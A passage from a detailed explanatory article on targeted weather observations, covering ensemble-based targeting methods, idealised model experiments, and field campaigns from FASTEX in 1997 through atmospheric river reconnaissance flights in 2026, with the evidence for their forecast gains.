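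NCEP scored about 50 flight tracks that planners had drawn in advance and compared the scores in a bar chart. It also produced a map showing, for each part of the ocean, the score of a small group of measurements centred there. Planners typically had to decide about 36 hours before the flight. In early 1999, Toth, Szunyogh and colleagues had modified an earlier ensemble method to pick the best track from a prepared set, and they noted that the decision could then be fully automated. Majumdar, Bishop and colleagues (2002) report in *Adaptive sampling with the ensemble transform Kalman filter. Part II* that the new filter was about ten times as fast as that earlier method, so planners could examine several forecast scenarios.

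### When the predicted reduction is wrong

The scores are accurate only if the ensemble contains the main patterns of forecast error, the assimilation system uses nearly the same error estimates as the filter, and the errors are small enough to grow linearly. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison of targeting methods that these conditions do not hold in practice.

With 25 differences, the filter can represent only errors that are combinations of them. If all the forecasts give the same wind over some patch of ocean, the estimated variance there is zero, so the expected error reduction from measuring that wind is also zero, even if every forecast is wrong.

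A small ensemble also produces correlations by chance, for instance between the wind in two places thousands of kilometres apart. The formula squares the covariance, so chance correlations of either sign tend to inflate the expected reduction. The usual remedy is *localisation*, which weakens the estimated correlations between distant points. *An examination of ensemble filter based adaptive observation* builds localisation into the ensemble transform Kalman filter.

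Hamill and Snyder tested what happens when the targeting method and the assimilation system use different error estimates. They used a simplified model of the atmosphere with no routine observations in its western third. When the assimilation system took its error estimates from the ensemble, larger predicted reductions in error generally went with larger actual ones. But when it used fixed estimates that ignored the day's weather, the actual reductions were much smaller than predicted, because the system gave the new readings the wrong weights.

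The same kind of mismatch affected a trial of the 2011 winter storm flights, which had little overall effect on ECMWF's forecasts. Hamill and colleagues say the mismatch may have contributed, but they do not think the targeting method was the main problem.

### Choosing several observations one at a time

Planners can score all 50 prepared tracks, but if they can put instruments anywhere, there are too many combinations to check. Even choosing 10 sites from 100 allows about 17 trillion. Planners usually use *greedy selection* instead. They choose the best single measurement, update $P$ as though they had already made it, then choose the best remaining measurement under the new $P$, and so on. The updated $P$ does not depend on the reading either, so they can draw up the whole list before taking any measurements.

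The update keeps planners from choosing sites that duplicate the same information. With the correlated errors in the toy atmosphere, measuring the coast alone removes 9.8 and measuring the Pacific alone removes 8.0. After the coast has been measured, the Pacific removes only another 3.8, so the two together remove 13.6 rather than 17.8. A planner who ranked sites once and took the top ten could easily end up with ten neighbouring sites that all measure the same error.

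Observations can also be redundant over time. On 20 separate occasions, Hamill and Snyder compared adding one targeted observation with adding one at a fixed site in the middle of the unobserved region. The targeted observation reduced the analysis error by more than 20% on average, and the fixed one by about 4.5%. They then repeated the comparison with an extra observation every 12 hours. Targeting still did better, but by much less. The earlier targeted observations had already removed the largest errors, and 12 hours was probably too short for them to grow back.

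Greedy selection does not always find the best set of observations, but for some measures of information it achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. *Forecast-Ensemble-Based Active Binary-Threshold Query Design for Interval Data Assimilation* (Hashimoto, Hashimoto and Kuroki, 2026) applies this classical result to weather observations. The guarantee requires that no observation becomes more valuable once another has been made, and reductions in forecast variance do not always meet that requirement.

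Suppose the forecast depends only on the temperature of a lower layer of air, which has an error variance of 1, while the layer above has an independent error variance of 4. A perfect satellite measurement of the sum of the two temperatures reduces the lower layer's error variance by 0.2, and a perfect measurement of the upper layer alone doesn't reduce it at all. Together, they give the lower temperature exactly and remove all of its error variance. A greedy planner picking two observations would start with a noisy thermometer in the lower layer ($r = 1$), which removes 0.5. Adding the satellite then removes another 0.06, which brings the total to 56% of what the best pair removes.

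### Uncertain sites and sensitive sites

Lorenz and Emanuel (1998), in *Optimal Sites for Supplementary Weather Observations*, compared targeting strategies in a model small enough to run for years of simulated weather. It has 40 sites around a circle of latitude, each with a single value $T_k$ that might represent temperature:

$$\frac{dT_k}{dt} = F - T_k + T_{k-1}\,(T_{k+1} - T_{k-2})$$

The constant $F$ supplies energy, the second term damps the patterns, and the last term moves them around the circle. With $F = 8$, the model is chaotic. Small errors double in about two days and spread eastward. Twenty neighbouring sites represent land and are observed every six hours. The other twenty represent an ocean with no routine observations, where each strategy can place one extra observation every six hours. The forecasts use a slightly smaller $F$ than the simulated truth, to imitate an imperfect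 weather model.

Observing the same ocean site every time gave disappointing results, because each new reading replaced a value that was already fairly good. The most successful practical strategy was *multiple replication*. Lorenz and Emanuel kept 15 alternative analyses, each using the same observations with different random errors added, and observed the ocean site where the analyses disagreed most. They also tried two strategies based on small disturbances to the analysis. "Breeding" lets the disturbances develop over many forecast cycles, and the singular-vector version finds the ones that would have grown most over the previous ten days.

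The table shows the typical forecast error over land, averaged over five runs of five years each. A worthless forecast would have an error of about 5.1.

| How the strategy chose the ocean site | 1 day | 3 days | 6 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.97 | 2.03 | 3.38 | 4.48 |
| Breeding | 0.71 | 1.62 | 2.97 | 4.20 |
| Singular vectors | 0.64 | 1.53 | 2.90 | 4.16 |
| Multiple replication | 0.48 | 1.29 | 2.71 | 4.05 |

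Multiple replication halved the one-day error compared with random choice, but by ten days most of the advantage had gone.

Lorenz and Emanuel also used an adjoint to find the ocean site that most affected the westernmost land site three or seven days later. The seven-day version did no better than random choice. The three-day version greatly improved the land site's one-day forecast but not the three-day forecast it was meant to improve, and its longer forecasts were worse than those from random choice. One reason was that it used $g$ without $P$, so it often chose the same few sites many times in a row, even after earlier observations had removed most of the error there.

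Another experiment removed the routine network and used only targeted observations. With multiple replication, three observations every six hours left an average analysis error of 0.42, four left 0.27 and five left 0.23. The fifth observation helped little because the error was already close to the instrument error of 0.2. Random placement needed nine observations to reach 0.29.

These results favour observing where the background is most uncertain, but Lorenz and Emanuel were careful about applying them to the atmosphere. The ocean in their model had no routine observations, which makes uncertainty unusually important. The model also lacks anything like a rapidly deepening storm, where repeated observations of the same area might stay useful.

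### Average error and worst error

In June 2026, Saito and Kotsuki (2026), in *Sparse Sensor Placement for Reducing Forecast Errors in Ensemble Kalman Filtering*, returned to the same 40 sites with a better assimilation method, an ensemble transform Kalman filter with 32 forecasts. They selected ocean sites greedily over ten simulated years and measured the errors of two-day forecasts. They compared three criteria:

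- The *information* criterion maximises what the observations reveal about the current state. Its first choice is the site with the largest current error variance relative to the instrument's.
- The *average* criterion minimises the total forecast error variance over all sites, as the ensemble transform Kalman filter does.
- The *worst-case* criterion minimises the variance of the forecast error pattern that has the largest variance, which is the largest eigenvalue of the forecast error covariance matrix.

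All three criteria did better than evenly spaced observations. The average and worst-case criteria also beat the information criterion, which, much like the winning strategy of 1998, targets places where current uncertainty is largest. Sensitivity therefore seems to help when planners combine it with uncertainty, as the formula does. The comparison with 1998 is imperfect, though, because the two studies assimilated their observations differently.

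The average and worst-case criteria can lead to different choices. Suppose the forecast has two independent error patterns with variances of 10 and 9, and one observation can cut either the first variance by 2 or the second by 6. Cutting the first leaves 8 and 9, which is better by the worst-case criterion because the largest variance is 9 instead of 10. Cutting the second leaves 10 and 3, which is better by the average criterion because the total is 13 instead of 17.

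With only a few observations, the two criteria produced similar forecasts in Saito and Kotsuki's experiments. The first observation under the worst-case criterion improved the forecast more than the first under either of the others. Its later gains shrank quickly because its sites were close together and targeted the same dominant error pattern. The average criterion's sites were more spread out, and each additional observation still helped.

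The worst-case criterion did only slightly better than the average criterion even on its own measure, the largest error variance, and it left more forecasts with a typical error of 1 or more. "Worst case" means the worst pattern of error within one forecast, so minimising it does not necessarily prevent the most bad forecasts. The worst-case criterion also took the most computing time. Saito and Kotsuki recommend the average criterion in general, and suggest the worst-case one where planners have few observations and mainly want to limit the largest error. Their experiments did not examine errors in the forecast model, and each observation measured a single value at a single site.

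### Yes-or-no questions

A reviewer of an AI interaction often gives a verdict, such as harmful or not harmful, instead of a measurement. Some weather observations are also yes-or-no answers. A resident may not be able to estimate the depth of a flood but can say whether the water has passed a mark on a bridge. In September 2026, Hashimoto and colleagues studied how to choose where to ask such questions and which threshold to use.

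The regression argument still works for a yes/no question if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. The expected reduction is the squared covariance between the answer and the forecast quantity, divided by the variance of the answer. If the forecast quantity is normally distributed and the question is whether it exceeds a threshold, an answer that is always correct removes 64% of the variance on average when the threshold is at the mean. The reduction falls to 44% with a threshold one standard deviation above the mean, and to 13% at two standard deviations, where the answer will almost certainly be "no". The best threshold therefore splits the ensemble roughly in half.

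The remaining variance depends on the answer. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, a "no" removes 11% of the variance, while a "yes", which comes about once in 44 times, removes 89%. Planners can no longer update $P$ exactly before they get the answer, so they must average over both possible answers or use an approximation. Hashimoto and colleagues tried both methods in the 40-site model. Averaging reduced the lowest error by less than 1% compared with the approximation, and took about eight times as long to select the questions.

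They asked 12 questions per cycle in the 40-site model and 128 in a simplified global wind model. The table shows the typical analysis error for the best version of each strategy.

| How they chose the questions | 40-site model | Global wind model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed places and one fixed threshold | 3.73 | 0.93 |
| Fixed places, threshold at the middle of the forecasts | 3.45 | 0.42 |
| Both places and thresholds chosen from the forecasts | 2.10 | 0.19 |

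In the 40-site model, always guessing the long-term average would give an error of about 3.6, by Lorenz and Emanuel's figures. Asking twelve badly chosen questions per cycle was therefore no better than guessing the average, while asking twelve well-chosen ones cut the error by about 40%.

Accounting for overlap between questions made surprisingly little difference. In the global model, greedy selection, which accounts for overlap, gave an error of 0.1945, while a simple ranking that ignored it gave 0.1937 in about a third of the selection time. Both methods put their 128 questions to only about 50 places. The repeated questions still helped because the simulation gave each answer an independent random error. If an observer made the same mistake each time, repeated questions would help much less.

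## What field campaigns found

Forecasters check whether a flight improved a forecast by comparing the one they issued with the one they would have issued without the extra measurements. The campaigns of the late 1990s reduced forecast errors by about 10% on average. A careful test of the 2011 flights found no significant gain, and more recent flights into Pacific storms have mostly brought gains of a few per cent.

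### Two ways to measure an observation's effect

A *data-denial experiment* runs the same forecasting system twice, once with a set of observations and once without. In a cycled experiment, the two runs stay separate for the whole season, and each produces its own background for every new analysis. The run without dropsondes therefore also lacks whatever earlier dropsondes contributed. In an uncycled experiment, both runs start from the same background, so the comparison measures only the direct effect of the latest flight.

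Evaluators also need something to treat as the truth. Direct measurements in the verification region are the safest choice, but they leave gaps. An analysis covers the whole map, but one that used the dropsonde data tends to agree with a forecast that used it too. This makes the dropsondes look more useful than they were, mainly in the first day or so of the forecast.

A data-denial experiment needs a second run of the entire system, and it gives one answer for all the withheld observations together. The adjoint model makes it possible to estimate the effect of each observation separately. Suppose the forecast quantity has an error of $e_b$ when the forecast starts from the background and $e_a$ when it starts from the analysis. If errors grow linearly, the change in squared error splits into one term for each reading:

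$$e_a^2 - e_b^2 = (e_a + e_b)\sum_i g^T K_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between reading $i$ and the value the background predicted for it. $K_i$ is the correction the assimilation makes to the initial state per unit of that difference, and $g$ is the sensitivity of the forecast to the initial state. The product $g^TK_id_i$ is therefore how much reading $i$ changes the forecast.

Suppose the background gives a coastal wind that is 4 metres per second too high. One dropsonde lowers the forecast by 1.5 and another raises it by 0.5, which leaves an error of 3. The squared error falls from 16 to 9. Since $e_a + e_b$ is 7, the first dropsonde contributes −1.5 × 7 = −10.5 and the second contributes 0.5 × 7 = +3.5, which add up to the change in squared error of −7.

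One backward run gives these contributions for millions of observations. Because the method assumes linear growth, it suits forecasts of about a day better than longer ones. It also measures each observation's contribution with all the others present. If the first dropsonde had failed, a neighbouring one might have supplied much the same correction, so a large contribution doesn't mean the forecast would have been much worse without that observation.

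### Why one improved forecast is weak evidence

According to a 2012 World Meteorological Organization (WMO) summary of targeting research, only 50 to 54% of observations, targeted or not, improve the forecast when assessed by the adjoint measure. Many observations with small effects bring more total benefit than a few observations do, according to the same summary.

An observation can reduce the error on average and still make a particular forecast worse, so the nearly half of observations that do so are not worthless. In the first section's example, a reading over the Pacific cut the error variance of the estimated temperature by 80%. If the errors are normally distributed, that reading still makes the estimate worse one time in four. Where the background was already accurate to half a degree, the same instrument makes the estimate worse 42% of the time. One observation among millions usually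 affects the forecast far less than either of these, so the theory predicts a success rate just above 50%.

A single success is therefore weak evidence that an observation was worth taking. Distinguishing a true success rate of 52% from a coin toss, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 2,500 independent trials. A whole flight should do better than a single reading, because its small gains add up. But suppose that a well-aimed flight improves 70% of forecasts and a useless one improves 50%. If the two are equally likely at the start, one improved forecast raises the probability that the flight was well aimed to only 58%, and one worse forecast lowers it to 38%.

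### The first campaigns, 1997 to 2003

The first campaign was the Fronts and Atlantic Storm-Track Experiment (FASTEX), in January and February 1997. Its targeting flights sampled the western Atlantic to improve forecasts for Europe. According to Toth and Szunyogh, its goal was to test different targeting methods in the field. It produced too few cases to show whether targeting improved forecasts. In *Adaptive Observations at NWS*, Toth, Moskaitis and colleagues (2002) report that three forecasts improved and two got worse.

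FASTEX showed that the methods could find places where corrections grow. In 11 of the 14 cases, the researchers compared the target with "mock targets", adjacent areas that the method rated as less sensitive. Forecast changes from the real targets' data grew much faster than those from the mock targets' data. A correction that grows can still be wrong, so this supports the sensitivity calculations more than the value of the flights.

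The North Pacific Experiment (NORPEX) followed from 14 January to 27 February 1998. Crews flew 38 missions, mainly from Hawaii and Alaska, and released about 700 dropsondes. Langland, Toth and colleagues report in *The North Pacific Experiment (NORPEX-98)* that the average two-day forecast error over western North America fell by about 10%. In individual cases it fell locally by up to 50%, but some forecasts got worse. The 10% reduction came from using the dropsondes together with a new set of satellite wind measurements, so it can't all be attributed to the dropsondes. In most cases, the dropsondes helped less when the analysis already included the satellite winds.

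The US Winter Storm Reconnaissance programme began in 1999. Forecasters chose the weather events they were worried about, and researchers used an ensemble method to choose where to fly. One or two aircraft flew on 15 occasions between 13 January and 10 February and released close to 500 dropsondes in total. *The effect of targeted dropsonde observations during the 1999 winter storm reconnaissance program* (Szunyogh, Toth and colleagues, 2000) describes a data-denial experiment that compared the US forecasting system's surface pressure, wind and rainfall forecasts for each verification region with and without the dropsonde data. The dropsondes improved 18 of 25 forecasts, made 5 worse and left 2 about the same. The largest errors in surface pressure fell by 10 to 20% on average.

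The table shows Toth and colleagues' count as of July 2002, excluding forecasts that hardly changed. CALJET was a campaign off California in March 1998.

| Campaign | Better with dropsondes | Worse with dropsondes |
|---|---|---|
| FASTEX, 1997 | 3 | 2 |
| NORPEX, 1998 (flights using NCEP's method) | 7 | 0 |
| CALJET, 1998 | 4 | 0 |
| Winter storm flights, 1999 | 18 | 5 |
| Winter storm flights, 2000 | 15 | 3 |
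| Winter storm flights, 2001 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 67 | 14 |

Luck alone is unlikely to explain this, since 18 or more successes out of 23 would occur only about once in 190 tries if dropsondes had no effect. However, the forecasts in a season aren't independent. The 25 cases of 1999 came from 15 sets of flights, because one set often served both the West Coast and the eastern states. If the dropsondes from one set corrected the background well, both forecasts could improve.

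The people who counted the successes had also developed the targeting method and helped run the flights. Their counts depended on how they chose and scored the cases. *Adaptive Observations at NCEP* (Toth, Szunyogh and colleagues, 2002) gives a preliminary count for 2001 of 16 forecasts better, 2 worse and 9 neutral. Six months later, after some changes to the cases and scores, the count was 20 better, 4 worse and 3 neutral. Both counts leave out the first five flight days of the season, when a software bug made the targeting calculations unreliable.

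In 1999, flights releasing about 30 dropsondes every other day reduced forecast errors by 10 to 20% where their effect was greatest. Toth, Szunyogh and colleagues compare this with the roughly 25 years that better observations had taken to reduce two-day forecast errors in the northern hemisphere by 10%. The comparison exaggerates the flights' effect, because the 25-year figure is an average over the whole hemisphere. *Issues in targeted observing* (Langland, 2005) gives a more useful summary of the campaigns up to then, with an average reduction of about 10% over regional verification areas.

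The Atlantic campaign of October to December 2003 tested whether forecasters could target observations with a whole network instead of a few research aircraft. They could ask for extra balloons from 66 stations in Europe and Canada and from 13 ships, and for extra reports from 550 airliners. Research aircraft also released dropsondes. In the 21 cases with extra data, the campaign collected 23,000 airliner reports, 214 balloon soundings from land and 65 from ships, and 277 dropsonde soundings.

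Richardson describes the average benefit as small but positive, with about twice as many cases improved as made worse. If that means 14 cases improved and 7 got worse, useless observations would do at least as well by chance about one time in ten. The effect also varied a good deal between forecasting models.

### Typhoons in 2008

In autumn 2008, the Pacific Asian campaign T-PARC had up to four aircraft available at once. Chou (2011) notes that earlier typhoon flights near Taiwan had been too few to show a statistically significant effect. T-PARC and the programmes that joined it made more than 1,500 extra soundings, many around the powerful typhoons Sinlaku and Jangmi. In *The Influence of Assimilating Dropsonde Data on Typhoon Track and Midlatitude Forecasts*, Weissmann, Harnisch and colleagues ran data-denial experiments with four forecasting systems. The table shows how much the dropsondes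 changed the average error in the typhoons' predicted positions, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Forecast length | ECMWF | Japan | NCEP | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | +3% | −6% | −18% | −16% |
| 2 days | −4% | +1% | −22% | −32% |
| 3 days | −1% | +2% | −27% | −32% |
| 5 days | −28% | – | −30% | – |

The American and Korean systems gained most because they had more error to remove. ECMWF and Japan used a more advanced assimilation method that handled more satellite data, and their forecasts were already better without dropsondes. For the first three days, NCEP's forecasts with dropsondes were still worse than ECMWF's without them. The same measurements can look very valuable or almost worthless, depending on the forecasting system used to test them.

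Most of the Japanese forecasts improved, but two became so much worse that they cancelled the average gain. Both had been almost perfect without the dropsondes, and both used data from an aircraft that had flown into the typhoon.

*Sensitivity of Typhoon Forecasts to Different Subsets of Targeted Dropsonde Observations* (Harnisch and Weissmann, 2010) divided the dropsondes into three groups by location and tested each with the ECMWF system. Dropsondes in a ring around the outer edge of the storm improved the track forecasts most. Those in distant areas that singular vectors had marked as sensitive had only a small effect, slightly positive on average. Large corrections to the analysis were a poor guide to which observations were useful. Dropsondes in the centre of the storm changed the analysis a great deal but hardly improved the forecasts, probably because the model's grid was too coarse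 to represent the centre properly.

Later in the storms' lives, crews flew several missions to improve forecasts over the North Pacific, in areas chosen with singular vectors and the ensemble transform Kalman filter. Weissmann and colleagues found that observations from this stage had a neutral or harmful effect on those forecasts. The earlier flights around Sinlaku improved the North Pacific forecasts most, apparently because better forecasts of the typhoon led to better forecasts of its effect on the weather farther east.

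ECMWF's gains came mostly from cycling, which lets dropsonde data improve the background for later analyses. In an experiment without cycling, the track forecasts did not improve significantly. Evaluating each flight in isolation would therefore have missed most of the benefit.

### The 2011 winter flights

By 2011, the winter storm programme had been operational for ten years, but nobody had recently tested it with a modern forecasting system. Members of a WMO-affiliated working group doubted that the early gains would hold up, so NOAA supplied one winter's dropsonde data and ECMWF ran its system with and without them. Hamill and colleagues studied 98 cases and 776 dropsondes between 10 January and 28 March. Aircraft flew from Alaska, Hawaii, Japan and the Gulf Coast, and forecasters rated 22 of the cases high priority, 62 medium and 14 low.

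Both runs were cycled and used about ten million other observations. The researchers measured forecast error in wind, temperature and surface pressure within 10 degrees of latitude and longitude of each target. They did this at the forecast length for which each flight had been planned, which ranged from 12 hours to five days. They expected the dropsondes to improve the forecasts significantly, with larger gains around the targets than over the continent as a whole, and to be especially important in dangerous weather.

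None of this happened. About as many forecasts got worse as got better, and the average difference was not statistically significant. The result was the same over a much larger region covering North America and the adjacent ocean. Rainfall forecasts for the contiguous United States showed no significant difference either. The researchers checked the forecasts against the analysis that included the dropsonde data, which if anything favoured the flights at short range.

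The cases that forecasters had rated high priority did not visibly gain more than the others, though this was a judgement from plots because the groups were too small for separate statistics. In 2001, by contrast, Toth and colleagues had found improvements in five of six high-priority cases, a very small sample. The priority rating reflected how severe the weather might be and how much it would affect people, neither of which necessarily makes an extra measurement more informative.

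Hamill and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result:

- Satellites, airliners and other sources supplied many more observations than in the 1990s.
- Better models and assimilation methods left less error for the dropsondes to correct.
- A handful of dropsondes could sample only part of each sensitive area.
- The mismatch between the targeting method and ECMWF's assimilation system, described earlier, may have reduced the gains.

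They add that many other observing systems might also show little effect if tested this way. The system already has ten million observations, so almost any small group of them may be dispensable.

The third explanation depends partly on an ambiguous number. The study gives 98 as the number of both flights and cases, or about eight dropsondes per flight. In earlier years, one flight often served several cases. If that was also true in 2011, there were fewer than 98 flights and each released more dropsondes. Even so, 776 dropsondes for 98 cases is a small sample compared with almost 500 for 25 cases in 1999.

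*Impact of Targeted Dropsonde Data on Mid-latitude Numerical Weather Forecasts*, a September 2012 presentation by Hamill, Cardinali and colleagues, concluded that forecast improvements could not justify the programme as it was then configured. According to the published study, fuel alone typically cost tens of thousands of dollars per flight. The study recommends targeting with satellites instead, for example by having them scan a sensitive area more often or by using more of the data they already collect there.

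The study also reports a contrary result from R. Gelaro, who applied NASA's adjoint method to the 2012 flights and found that in several cases the dropsondes greatly reduced the global error of one-day forecasts. No one had yet checked this with a data-denial experiment. Both results can be right, because the adjoint method measures what the dropsondes contributed alongside all the other observations, while a data-denial experiment measures how well the system forecasts without them. Gelaro's result also concerned a different winter, a different system and only one-day forecasts.

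The WMO's 2012 summary is milder than that year's presentation. It describes the value of targeted data outside the tropics as small but positive on average, and in need of further evaluation. The 2011 study does not rule out such a small effect, because a gain of 2% could easily go undetected among 98 cases that differ widely.

### Atmospheric rivers

An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of air that carries a lot of water vapour and can bring very heavy rain when it reaches a coast. The Atmospheric River Reconnaissance programme has flown into these bands over the Pacific since 2016. CW3E, a research centre in San Diego, leads it together with NOAA. *Evaluation of 2026 AR Recon Observations* (Zheng, 2026) reports that by 2026 the programme had made 367 flights and released 9,050 dropsondes, about 25 per flight.

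The planners combine sensitivity calculations with knowledge of how these storms work. Their main target is the core of the atmospheric river, in roughly the lowest three kilometres of the atmosphere, where clouds above often block satellites' view. The programme uses more dropsondes per flight and puts them where other instruments measure least, which addresses two of the explanations for the 2011 result.

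The most detailed evaluation, *Impacts of Dropsonde Observations on Forecasts of Atmospheric Rivers and Associated Precipitation*, covers 22 observing periods in 2019 and 2020. DeHaan, Wilson and colleagues ran data-denial experiments with both the ECMWF and NCEP systems. They measured rainfall and *vapour transport*, which is how much water vapour the air is carrying, calculated from wind and humidity.

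The effect of extra observations can differ between forecasts started only a day apart, as it did for one storm in February 2019. An aircraft released 26 dropsondes east of Hawaii on 11 February. In the forecast that started that day, the dropsondes reduced the average error in California's rainfall four days later from 29 to 16 millimetres a day. In the forecast that started the next day, they reduced the one-day error in vapour transport from 72 to 65 units but raised the two-day error from 87 to 93.

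Across all observing periods, the results were better for vapour transport than for rain. The table shows how many ECMWF forecasts differed significantly between the two runs. It counts some forecasts more than once because the researchers tested several thresholds for heavy rain and strong vapour transport.

| What the researchers measured | Better with dropsondes | Worse with dropsondes |
|---|---|---|
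| Size of error in vapour transport | 19 | 8 |
| Size of error in rainfall | 32 | 23 |
| Same, without one-day forecasts | 31 | 16 |
| Match between forecast and actual rain patterns | 18 | 25 |
| Same, without one-day forecasts | 17 | 12 |

Rainfall forecasts one day ahead mostly got worse. DeHaan and colleagues suggest that these forecasts were already good, which left less to improve. The NCEP system also gave better forecasts of vapour transport. Its rainfall forecasts got worse in more cases than they improved, but the average improvement was larger than the average decline.

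The findings are difficult to judge because they cover two systems, several thresholds, five forecast lengths and several scores, so some favourable and some unfavourable results will appear by chance. The researchers also counted only places and times where they could reasonably expect the dropsondes to have an effect. That is a sensible way to test whether targeting works, but it gives a higher figure than an average over all forecasts would.

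DeHaan and colleagues cite other work that applied the adjoint method to the 2018 flights. In the US Navy's system, one dropsonde observation could reduce forecast error more than twice as much as one from a North American weather balloon.

#### Results since 2022

CW3E's *Evaluation of GFSv16 for Near-Real-Time Data Impact Studies* (2026) summarises a data-denial study of the winter of 2022. Dropsondes helped most in moderate to strong atmospheric rivers, particularly when crews released them in the core. For severe storms in Washington and Oregon, rainfall forecast errors fell by 20 to 40%. Those figures are for selected high-impact events, and results varied between cases.

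Dropsondes also improved ECMWF's forecasts in 2023 and 2024, according to CW3E's *Impacts of atmospheric river reconnaissance dropsondes on ECMWF Integrated Forecasting System precipitation forecasts* (2025). In California, rainfall forecasts improved at lead times of 24 to 36 hours and, by a larger amount, at 72 to 96 hours. The researchers think the first improvement may come from flights out of California and the second from flights out of Hawaii, whose data take longer to affect the coast. In the Pacific Northwest, forecasts improved mainly at 48 to 72 hours. Over the western United States as a whole, the dropsondes generally improved forecasts up to four days ahead, except around 48 hours.

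The NCEP system showed similar timing in 2023, with two periods of improvement in California and a peak at around 72 hours in the Northwest. This agreement is better evidence than the size of any single gain, because the same pattern is unlikely to appear in two different systems by chance. However, both systems used the same dropsondes and forecast the same storms, so their results are not fully independent.

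Average gains over a whole season are much smaller than the gains in selected storms. NOAA reports that rainfall forecasts for the western states improved by 1.6 to 3.2% across 40 observing periods in 2024, depending on the rain threshold and the score. For 2026, it reports that errors in vapour transport where atmospheric rivers reached the West Coast fell by about 3.6% and 6.9% in forecasts one and five days ahead, apparently in that order. NOAA measured these errors against its own analysis, which used the dropsonde data, so the one-day figure may be somewhat too favourable.

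Zheng's preliminary results for 2026, from another forecasting system, cover the starting conditions rather than the forecasts. The dropsondes improved the starting conditions in 75% of the observing periods, had a neutral effect in 20% and made them worse in 5%. Zheng attributes the failures to the assimilation system, which had imperfect estimates of the background errors and treated all observations as simultaneous.

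Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who run the programme. Zheng works at CW3E, and Vijay Tallapragada of NOAA, who led the 2022 study, co-leads the programme. Scientists at ECMWF took part in the 2019–2020 and 2023–2024 studies, which provides some outside scrutiny, but the programme's other co-leader, Martin Ralph of CW3E, co-authored both. The 2011 study deserves particular weight because it reported no gain even though one of its authors had helped develop the targeting method.

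The newer results do not show that the 2011 study was wrong. The later flights used more dropsondes, concentrated on one kind of storm and were meant mainly to improve forecasts for one coast. Evaluators also measured rain and vapour transport there, while Hamill and colleagues mainly measured wind, temperature and pressure at targets across the country. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from better targeting.

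### Practical failures

Many flights never tested the theory properly because they sampled only part of the target. Langland found partial sampling in most cases up to 2005, and the WMO's summary lists aircraft range as a constraint. In the two-storm study, a target needed to cover 3 million square kilometres, and eight dropsondes at that study's 280-kilometre spacing represent only about a fifth of that area. Planners can spread them more widely, but only along a route the aircraft can fly. On three days in 2001, they sent two aircraft because one could not cover the area they wanted.

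The procedure required a delay between choosing a case and observing it. In the 2011 programme, planners submitted their request two days before the flight. The Atlantic campaign of 2003 required two teleconferences a day, and Richardson concluded that real-time targeting would need much more automation. ECMWF and its partners built a web-based system that made the 2008 European trial far more efficient, but it couldn't get observations from ships or airliners in areas where there were none.

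The T-PARC teams also lacked clearance to fly in Chinese airspace, so they made only two flights for Typhoon Sinlaku while it was there, from 13 to 15 September 2008.

Data can also be lost or mislabelled after a successful flight. In the 2019 and 2020 seasons, some dropsonde reports reached one forecasting centre but not the other. ECMWF had a more serious problem in 2008, when its operational system assigned the wrong time to a significant share of the dropsondes. Some of the times were off by several hours. For the first three days, its typhoon forecasts were slightly worse than they would have been without the dropsondes. Researchers discovered the fault only after the campaign, although it had also affected earlier years and flights over the Atlantic. ECMWF corrected its procedure in June 2009.

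## Targeted against random observation, and the effect of existing coverage

The field campaigns could not show whether their gains came from good placement or from more data. Twenty dropsondes in a sensitive area may improve a forecast, but the same number elsewhere over the Pacific might improve it nearly as much. To separate the two effects, researchers have to compare targeted data with a similar amount of data from randomly chosen areas, over many forecasts.

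A team at ECMWF published such a comparison in 2007. Buizza, Cardinali and colleagues (2007), in *The value of targeted observations Part II*, list four weaknesses of the earlier campaigns:

- Aircraft often covered only part of the target area, and sometimes missed it completely.
- As far as the team knew, no one had compared targets with random or fixed areas of similar size. (The two-storm study had done so only with simulated soundings.)
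- The size of the target and the number of extra observations varied a lot from case to case.
- Most studies had no more than about 50 cases, usually ones that researchers had picked because the weather looked interesting.

### The ECMWF experiments

The team used existing observations over the ocean from satellites, airliners, ships and buoys instead of flying its own aircraft, and controlled which observations the forecasting system could use. The experiments covered 183 days, from December 2003 to February 2004 and from June to August 2004. One set tested how Pacific data affected two-day forecasts for North America, from the west coast to about the Mississippi. Another tested how Atlantic data affected forecasts for Europe.

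Every 12 hours, the team computed the ten leading total-energy singular vectors for the verification region and targeted the 100 ocean grid points where these had the most energy. The points cover a little over 3 million square kilometres at the latitudes of most Pacific storms, about the size that the two-storm study had found necessary. The random area was a rough circle of 100 ocean points around a randomly chosen centre. In the Pacific, each kind of area contained about 8% of the ocean's readings from a typical satellite channel and a little over 20% of its aircraft temperature readings, so the comparison was also fair in the amount of data.

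Some runs started with no ocean data and added only the data from the target or the random area. Others started with all the ocean data and removed the data from one of those areas. Every run was cycled.

### Results for the Pacific in winter

The table shows the typical error in the predicted height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface. This surface is about five and a half kilometres up, and forecasters use it to identify large-scale weather patterns.

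| Pacific observations used | Two-day error over North America (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.49 |
| Random area only | 23.18 |
| Target area only | 19.93 |
| All except the target area | 18.06 |
| All except the random area | 17.11 |
| All | 16.96 |

The empty-ocean error was 27.49 metres. Adding targeted data reduced it by 27.5%, adding random data by 15.7%, and adding all the Pacific data by 38.3%. The target area alone therefore gave 72% of the full benefit, and the random area gave 41%. Day to day, targeted data did clearly worse than random data in only two short spells of the winter.

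With full coverage, the effects were much smaller. Removing the targeted data raised the error by 1.10 metres, and removing the random data raised it by 0.15 metres. Buizza and colleagues give these losses as 4.0% and 0.5% of the empty-ocean error, so they can be compared with the gains above. A forecaster would notice the change relative to the full-coverage error of 16.96 metres, which is 6.5% for the targeted data and 0.9% for the random data.

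The difference between targeted and random data was statistically significant at the 0.1% level in both kinds of experiment, so placement mattered. But more data also helped wherever the team put it, as long as the ocean had no other observations. Random data gave more than half the improvement that targeted data did.

### The Atlantic, and summer

The contrast was weaker in the other three combinations of ocean and season. To avoid the problem of different baselines, the next table gives the changes in metres, calculated from the average errors that Buizza and colleagues report. A positive number means the data improved the forecast.

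| Ocean and season | Targeted data, empty ocean | Random data, empty ocean | Targeted data, full coverage | Random data, full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific, winter | 7.56 | 4.31 | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| Pacific, summer | 2.67 | 1.96 | 0.24 | −0.15 |
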